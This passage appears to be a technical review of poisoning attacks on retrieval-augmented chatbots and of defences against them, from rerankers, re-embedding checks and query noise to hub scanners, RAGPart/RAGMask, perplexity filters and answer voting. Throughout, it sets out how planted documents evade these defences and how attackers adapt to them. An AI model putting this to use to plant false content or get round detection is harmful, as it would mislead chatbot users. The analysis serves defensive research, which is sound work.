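Nie and colleagues attribute much of the fall to chunking. For each document, they divided the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's similarity to the query. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was 0.30 to 0.34 for the earlier attacks and 0.81 for CRCP. They found that a reranker reliably kept a chunk only when the ratio was at least 0.70.

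There are reasons to doubt this explanation. A chunk of 128 characters holds only about 20 words, and a document no longer than one chunk isn't split. The PoisonedRAG figure is also odd, because a typical search question fits easily into 128 characters. One of the chunks should therefore contain most or all of the question and be very similar to the query.

The main test probably used 512-character chunks, since CRCP's success rates there were 89% to 96%, compared with only about 70% to 86% at 128 characters. At 512 characters the earlier attacks had median ratios of roughly 0.7, so around half of their documents should have survived. If so, much of the defence must have come from the reranker.

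CRCP's success depends on what the attacker knows. In the main setting, the attacker has open models of the same type as the target's, including its reranker. When Nie and colleagues left the reranker out of CRCP's objective, success with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%. They describe this as the largest fall from removing any one component, but in their table, success fell further, to 43%, when they removed the component that keeps each chunk coherent. The experiment supports designing an attack for the whole pipeline, but it doesn't establish which part matters most.

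### A smaller fall for fluent documents

Qian found a much smaller loss for SilentRetrieval, the attack that edits a genuine passage and adds a false claim. The reranker was MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model with 22 million parameters.

| Search system | Planted document in the top five | Planted document in the top ten | Chatbot endorses the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
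| Vector search and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid search | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Adding keyword search made little difference, probably because each document kept many of the original passage's relevant words. Reranking reduced the effect more, especially with larger rerankers. Without keyword search, the smaller reranker cut the top-ten rate to 73.2% and added 120 milliseconds to each search, while one ten times the size cut it to 68.4% and added 340 milliseconds.

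Qian also let the attacker adapt by including the reranker's scores in the optimisation. Against hybrid search with a reranker, this raised the top-ten rate from 67.3% to 71.6% and the preparation time per document from 15 minutes to 51. Against the reranker alone, it raised the rate from 73.2% to 79.4%. In both cases the attacker used the same family of reranker as the defender, so these figures don't show how well an attacker would do against an unknown reranker.

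The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Qian used ready-made passages, so there was no chunking step to break up the planted text. The studies also scored success differently. On Natural Questions with vector search alone, Nie and colleagues report success rates of 90% to 96% for Joint-GCG, while Qian reports 62.8% for one planted document per question, with GPT-4 judging whether the chatbot endorsed the false answer. The difference in how much of its effect each attack lost is still plausible, because a reranker favours text that answers the question, and SilentRetrieval's documents look like answers.

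### Checking vectors against their text

An operator who re-embeds a document can spot an edited vector because it no longer matches the new one, and a bigger gain in similarity leaves a bigger mismatch. If an edit reduces the angle between the document and the query from θ to θ′, it must turn the vector by at least θ − θ′. The cosine between the stored vector and the fresh one can therefore be no higher than

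cos(θ − θ′)

Projection turns the vector straight towards the query, so it reaches this limit exactly. If it raises a document's cosine with the query from 0.3 to 0.8, the stored vector has a cosine of 0.81 with the embedding of the document's own text. On a model such as E5, whose embeddings are crowded together, a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves that second cosine at 0.94. Even a rise from 0.85 to 0.9 leaves it at 0.995, which is still detectable if the index stores vectors precisely. No other edit can keep the stored vector closer to the embedding of its text for the same rise.

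These values are calculated from geometry, not measured in an experiment. To run the check, the operator needs the original text, the same encoder version, and the same chunk boundaries and query or passage labels. Some indexes compress their vectors, so the operator has to allow for small mismatches. If the system ranks by raw dot product, the check must also compare vector lengths.

The check takes fairly little compute. Pathak and Sharma found that a large encoder took 26.4 milliseconds to embed one document on a laptop. At that speed, checking a million documents one after another would take a little over seven hours. Spot checks work well against large attacks. If 1% of vectors are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample that size would almost certainly miss a single edited vector among a million. The operator could catch that one by checking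 the top ten documents at each search, which would add about a quarter of a second at the same speed.

Planted text passes this check because the encoder produces the stored vector from it. Vectors from a backdoored encoder also pass, for the same reason. The check therefore protects against attackers who can write vectors, including anyone who publishes a dataset with false embeddings, but not against ordinary corpus poisoning.

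### Why adding noise to the query may not help

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack. The system makes several noisy copies of the query's embedding,

q′ = q + δε

where ε is random noise and δ sets its strength. It searches with the original and with every copy, then scores each document d by

S(d) = ω₁f(d) + ω₂/r(d)

where f(d) is the share of searches that return d, r(d) is its average rank in those searches, and the weights ω₁ and ω₂ balance the two. The system keeps the documents with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues expect planted documents to lose their high ranks when the query moves.

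The geometry suggests the opposite for a document whose vector is almost parallel to the query. Take the extreme case, where the planted vector equals q and has length 1. Let d be a genuine document's vector, also of length 1, with a cosine of c to the query. The planted document's lead over it in a noisy search is

(q − d) · (q + δε) = (1 − c) + δ(q − d) · ε

Each coordinate of ε is an independent standard normal value, so the last term averages zero and has a standard deviation of δ√(2 − 2c). The genuine document overtakes only if the noise goes against the planted one by more than

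√((1 − c)/2) / δ

standard deviations. The table uses a genuine document with a cosine of 0.9 to the query and embeddings with 768 coordinates. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that this document swaps places with another genuine one, whose cosines are 0.88 with the query and 0.85 with the first document.

| δ | Typical length of the noise (the query's is 1) | Genuine document overtakes the planted one | Two genuine documents swap places |
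|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | Practically never | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | About 1 in 260,000 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.3% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 13% | 43% |

At δ = 0.05 the noise is longer than the query itself, but the planted document almost always stays in first place. Most of the noise is perpendicular to the two documents being compared and doesn't affect their scores. The genuine documents, however, often swap ranks.

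The scoring rule then makes the problem worse by rewarding higher ranks. A document that comes first in every search gets the highest possible score, ω₁ + ω₂, while a genuine document that appears every time but has an average rank of 2.5 gets only ω₁ + 0.4ω₂. The defence can still help when the planted document is only slightly ahead, but strong noise also damages ordinary results.

### Mixed results from the noise defence

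Wang and colleagues tested the defence on BBQ's gender questions, with four language models and both positive and negative contexts. The bias rate fell in seven of the eight combinations, by between 17% and 60% of its previous value. For GPT-4o-mini in positive contexts, it rose to 63.6%, which they describe as 11.4% worse.

That increase implies a rate of about 57% without the defence, but the paper's main attack results give 80% for the same model and questions. Some of the differences probably arise because the defence tables count answers differently. Their bias rate and accuracy add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out answers such as "can't be determined". But leaving those answers out would raise the 80% to about 92%, so it doesn't explain the lower rate here. The implied rates for GPT-4o-mini, 57% on positive questions and 50% on negative ones, match those given elsewhere in the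 paper for a rival corpus poisoning attack. This could be a coincidence, or the defence may have been tested against a different attack from the one intended.

The counts behind these percentages are also very small. The simplest fractions that give 57.1% and 63.6% are 4/7 and 7/11, so a few answers could account for the apparent worsening. The same caution applies to the improvements.

A second stage adds instructions to be fair, with stronger wording when the retrieved documents look more biased. With both stages, the bias rate fell to zero in two of the eight combinations. But in two others it was higher than with the noise defence alone, rising from 44% to 67% for Qwen-2.5-32B on negative questions and from 45% to 67% for Llama-3-8B on positive ones. Swings like these are to be expected with so few questions.

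The experiment measured the chatbots' answers but not how often planted documents stayed in the search results, so it can't show whether the noise removed those documents.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector*, a scanner from researchers at Cisco, the software security organisation OWASP and Tel Aviv University, takes almost the reverse approach to query noise. It treats a document that keeps appearing under noisy queries as more suspicious, on the grounds that hubs sit in central positions. In the researchers' tests, adding noise changed the number of searches that returned the strongest hubs by less than 4%, while the counts for weaker hubs changed by up to 68%. The researchers nevertheless present the check mainly as a way to catch weaker hubs. Stability alone therefore doesn't clearly show whether a document is safe or malicious.

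### Scanning for hubs

The scanner's main signal is simpler, a count of how often each item reaches the top 20 across about 10,000 sample searches, with more weight given to high positions. The scanner flags items that appear far more often than is normal for the collection. A second signal measures the range of topics among the queries that return an item.

The researchers planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. When an operator reviewed the ten most suspicious items, nine were planted hubs. When the operator reviewed the top 20, all ten hubs were among them, along with ten false alarms. In a similar collection of financial texts, the five most suspicious items were the five planted hubs.

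Hubs aimed at one topic were harder to find. The researchers planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless items that ranked highly for all kinds of queries. The harmless items took all ten places on the review list, so the scan found none of the malicious ones. When the sample searches were limited to the targeted topic, the scan found all ten. An operator wouldn't know which topic was targeted, so they would have to scan topic by topic. The Black-Hole Attack could pose a similar problem, because each of its vectors mainly attracts queries near one cluster.

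To estimate false alarms, the researchers scanned a million ordinary passages from MS MARCO. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean checking 1,000 harmless passages. A cutoff score of 10 would have raised no false alarms, because every passage scored below it, and would still have caught the planted hubs in the earlier tests, which scored 13 to 17. However, those hubs were in much smaller collections, and nobody planted any in the million passages, so the comparison doesn't show that a hub there would also score above 10.

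The scanner also works less well when the attacker plants many items. Its main signal separated planted items from genuine ones perfectly when planted items made up no more than 2% of a collection. At 10%, a planted item scored higher than a genuine one 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the collection. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the scanner.

### Checking documents before they enter

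With periodic scans, a hub can affect search results until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma instead check each document before it enters the index. Their system calculates how many of 5,571 stored test queries would return the new document in their top ten results. If too many would, it holds the document for review. They set the limit so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it, which puts the limit at only about four queries.

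The check caught every hub whose vector the attacker had optimised directly for a wide range of queries. When the attacker had to produce actual text, it caught 91% on average, with runs ranging from 79% to 100%. On E5-large-v2, a crowded model, it caught only 58% of hubs aimed at a topic. The check made adding a document take about 3% longer.

The check's false alarms fall mainly on useful documents. It flagged 86% of organic hubs, the genuine documents that ordinary queries retrieve most often, but only 1.1% of overview passages and 1.2% of random documents. On a second collection, it flagged 94% of organic hubs. Pathak and Sharma defined organic hubs as the top 1% of 100,000 documents, so the check would hold back about 860 of them. If it flags 1.2% of the whole collection, organic hubs would account for roughly seven in ten of its alarms. Counting queries can't separate organic hubs from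 malicious ones, so someone has to look at where each document came from.

Pathak and Sharma gave their attacker knowledge of the defence, but not the test queries. The attacker tried to rank highly for one topic while staying low elsewhere. The defence caught 92.5% of hubs that reached the top ten for a quarter of their topic's queries, but only 36% of those that did so for 7% of queries. The hubs that reached fewer queries were harder to catch but also did much less harm. Pathak and Sharma did not test attacks that spread the work over many documents.

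Hub detection is a defence against broad attacks, whether they use text or vectors, but a poor one against an attacker who knows exactly what a user will ask. Such single-query attacks matter more here. A vector projected towards one query may appear in very few of the test queries' result lists. An attacker who edits a vector after the document has entered the index avoids the check altogether.

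### Weakening the suspicious part of a text

A planted document often ranks highly because of a small part of its text. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that try to reduce that part's influence.

RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of every possible group of k fragments, searches with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear most often. Averaging is meant to dilute the effect of a few optimised words while doing little harm to genuine documents, since any fragment of a genuine document should have an embedding similar to that of the whole.

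Five fragments can be combined into ten different groups of three. If two fragments contain optimised words, nine of the groups include at least one of them, but only three include both. If a group needs at least two such fragments to raise the document's rank, the attack succeeds in only three groups, and a majority vote removes the document. With three such fragments, seven groups contain at least two, and the protection fails. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume this threshold of two, but a strong enough fragment could raise the rank on its own.

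At search time, RAGMask hides short stretches of each candidate document in turn and measures how much the similarity to the query drops. It leaves out any stretch that causes a large drop when hidden, then ranks the candidates again. RAGMask has to embed the text again to do this, so it should also undo an edit to a stored vector as long as the final ranking uses only the new embeddings, though Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't test that.

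The tests of both defences used Natural Questions and FiQA with four retrievers. The attacker tried to promote three random documents for each of 512 queries. The four attacks were two kinds of gradient attack, one using the query itself, and one using a language model trained to paraphrase the document. Both defences reduced the success of all four. On average RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask did less damage to ordinary search. RAGPart needs ten vectors per document in the example above, and RAGMask has to run the encoder many times for each query.

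A simpler filter based on perplexity failed against the readable attacks. On Natural Questions, average perplexity fell from 143 for unaltered documents to 119 after the attacker added the query and 74 after the paraphrase, so the attacked documents looked more natural than the originals. Qian found a similar result with SilentRetrieval. A perplexity limit of 50 caught 94% of Joint-GCG's documents but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's, and nearly 5% of genuine passages would also exceed it. Two trained detectors caught 32% and 34%.

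The gradient attacks in the RAGPart and RAGMask tests were weak because Pathmanathan and colleagues limited the search to save computing time. They say the stronger retrievers, multilingual E5 and GTE, needed a longer search, which they ran in a smaller test. They also argue that attackers would struggle to adapt to RAGPart, since a few fragments would need embeddings with unusually large norms to dominate the average, but this holds only if the rest of the document is irrelevant to the query.

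Neither defence has anything to remove when the whole document is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. It closely matches a question about France's capital, and a retriever cannot detect that the answer is wrong. SilentRetrieval's documents are close to this case.

The system can still compare what different documents claim. Qian tested a defence in which the language model answers separately from each retrieved passage and the system takes the most common answer. This cut the share of false answers from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages, and to 31.4% with ten. One planted document normally supplies only one of the five votes, so the attacks that still worked were probably on questions where the genuine passages didn't agree on an answer. Combining the vote over ten passages with hybrid search and a reranker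 lowered the rate to 21.3%, but each answer took 11 times as long. The adaptive attack was tested against the reranker and hybrid search, but not against the vote.
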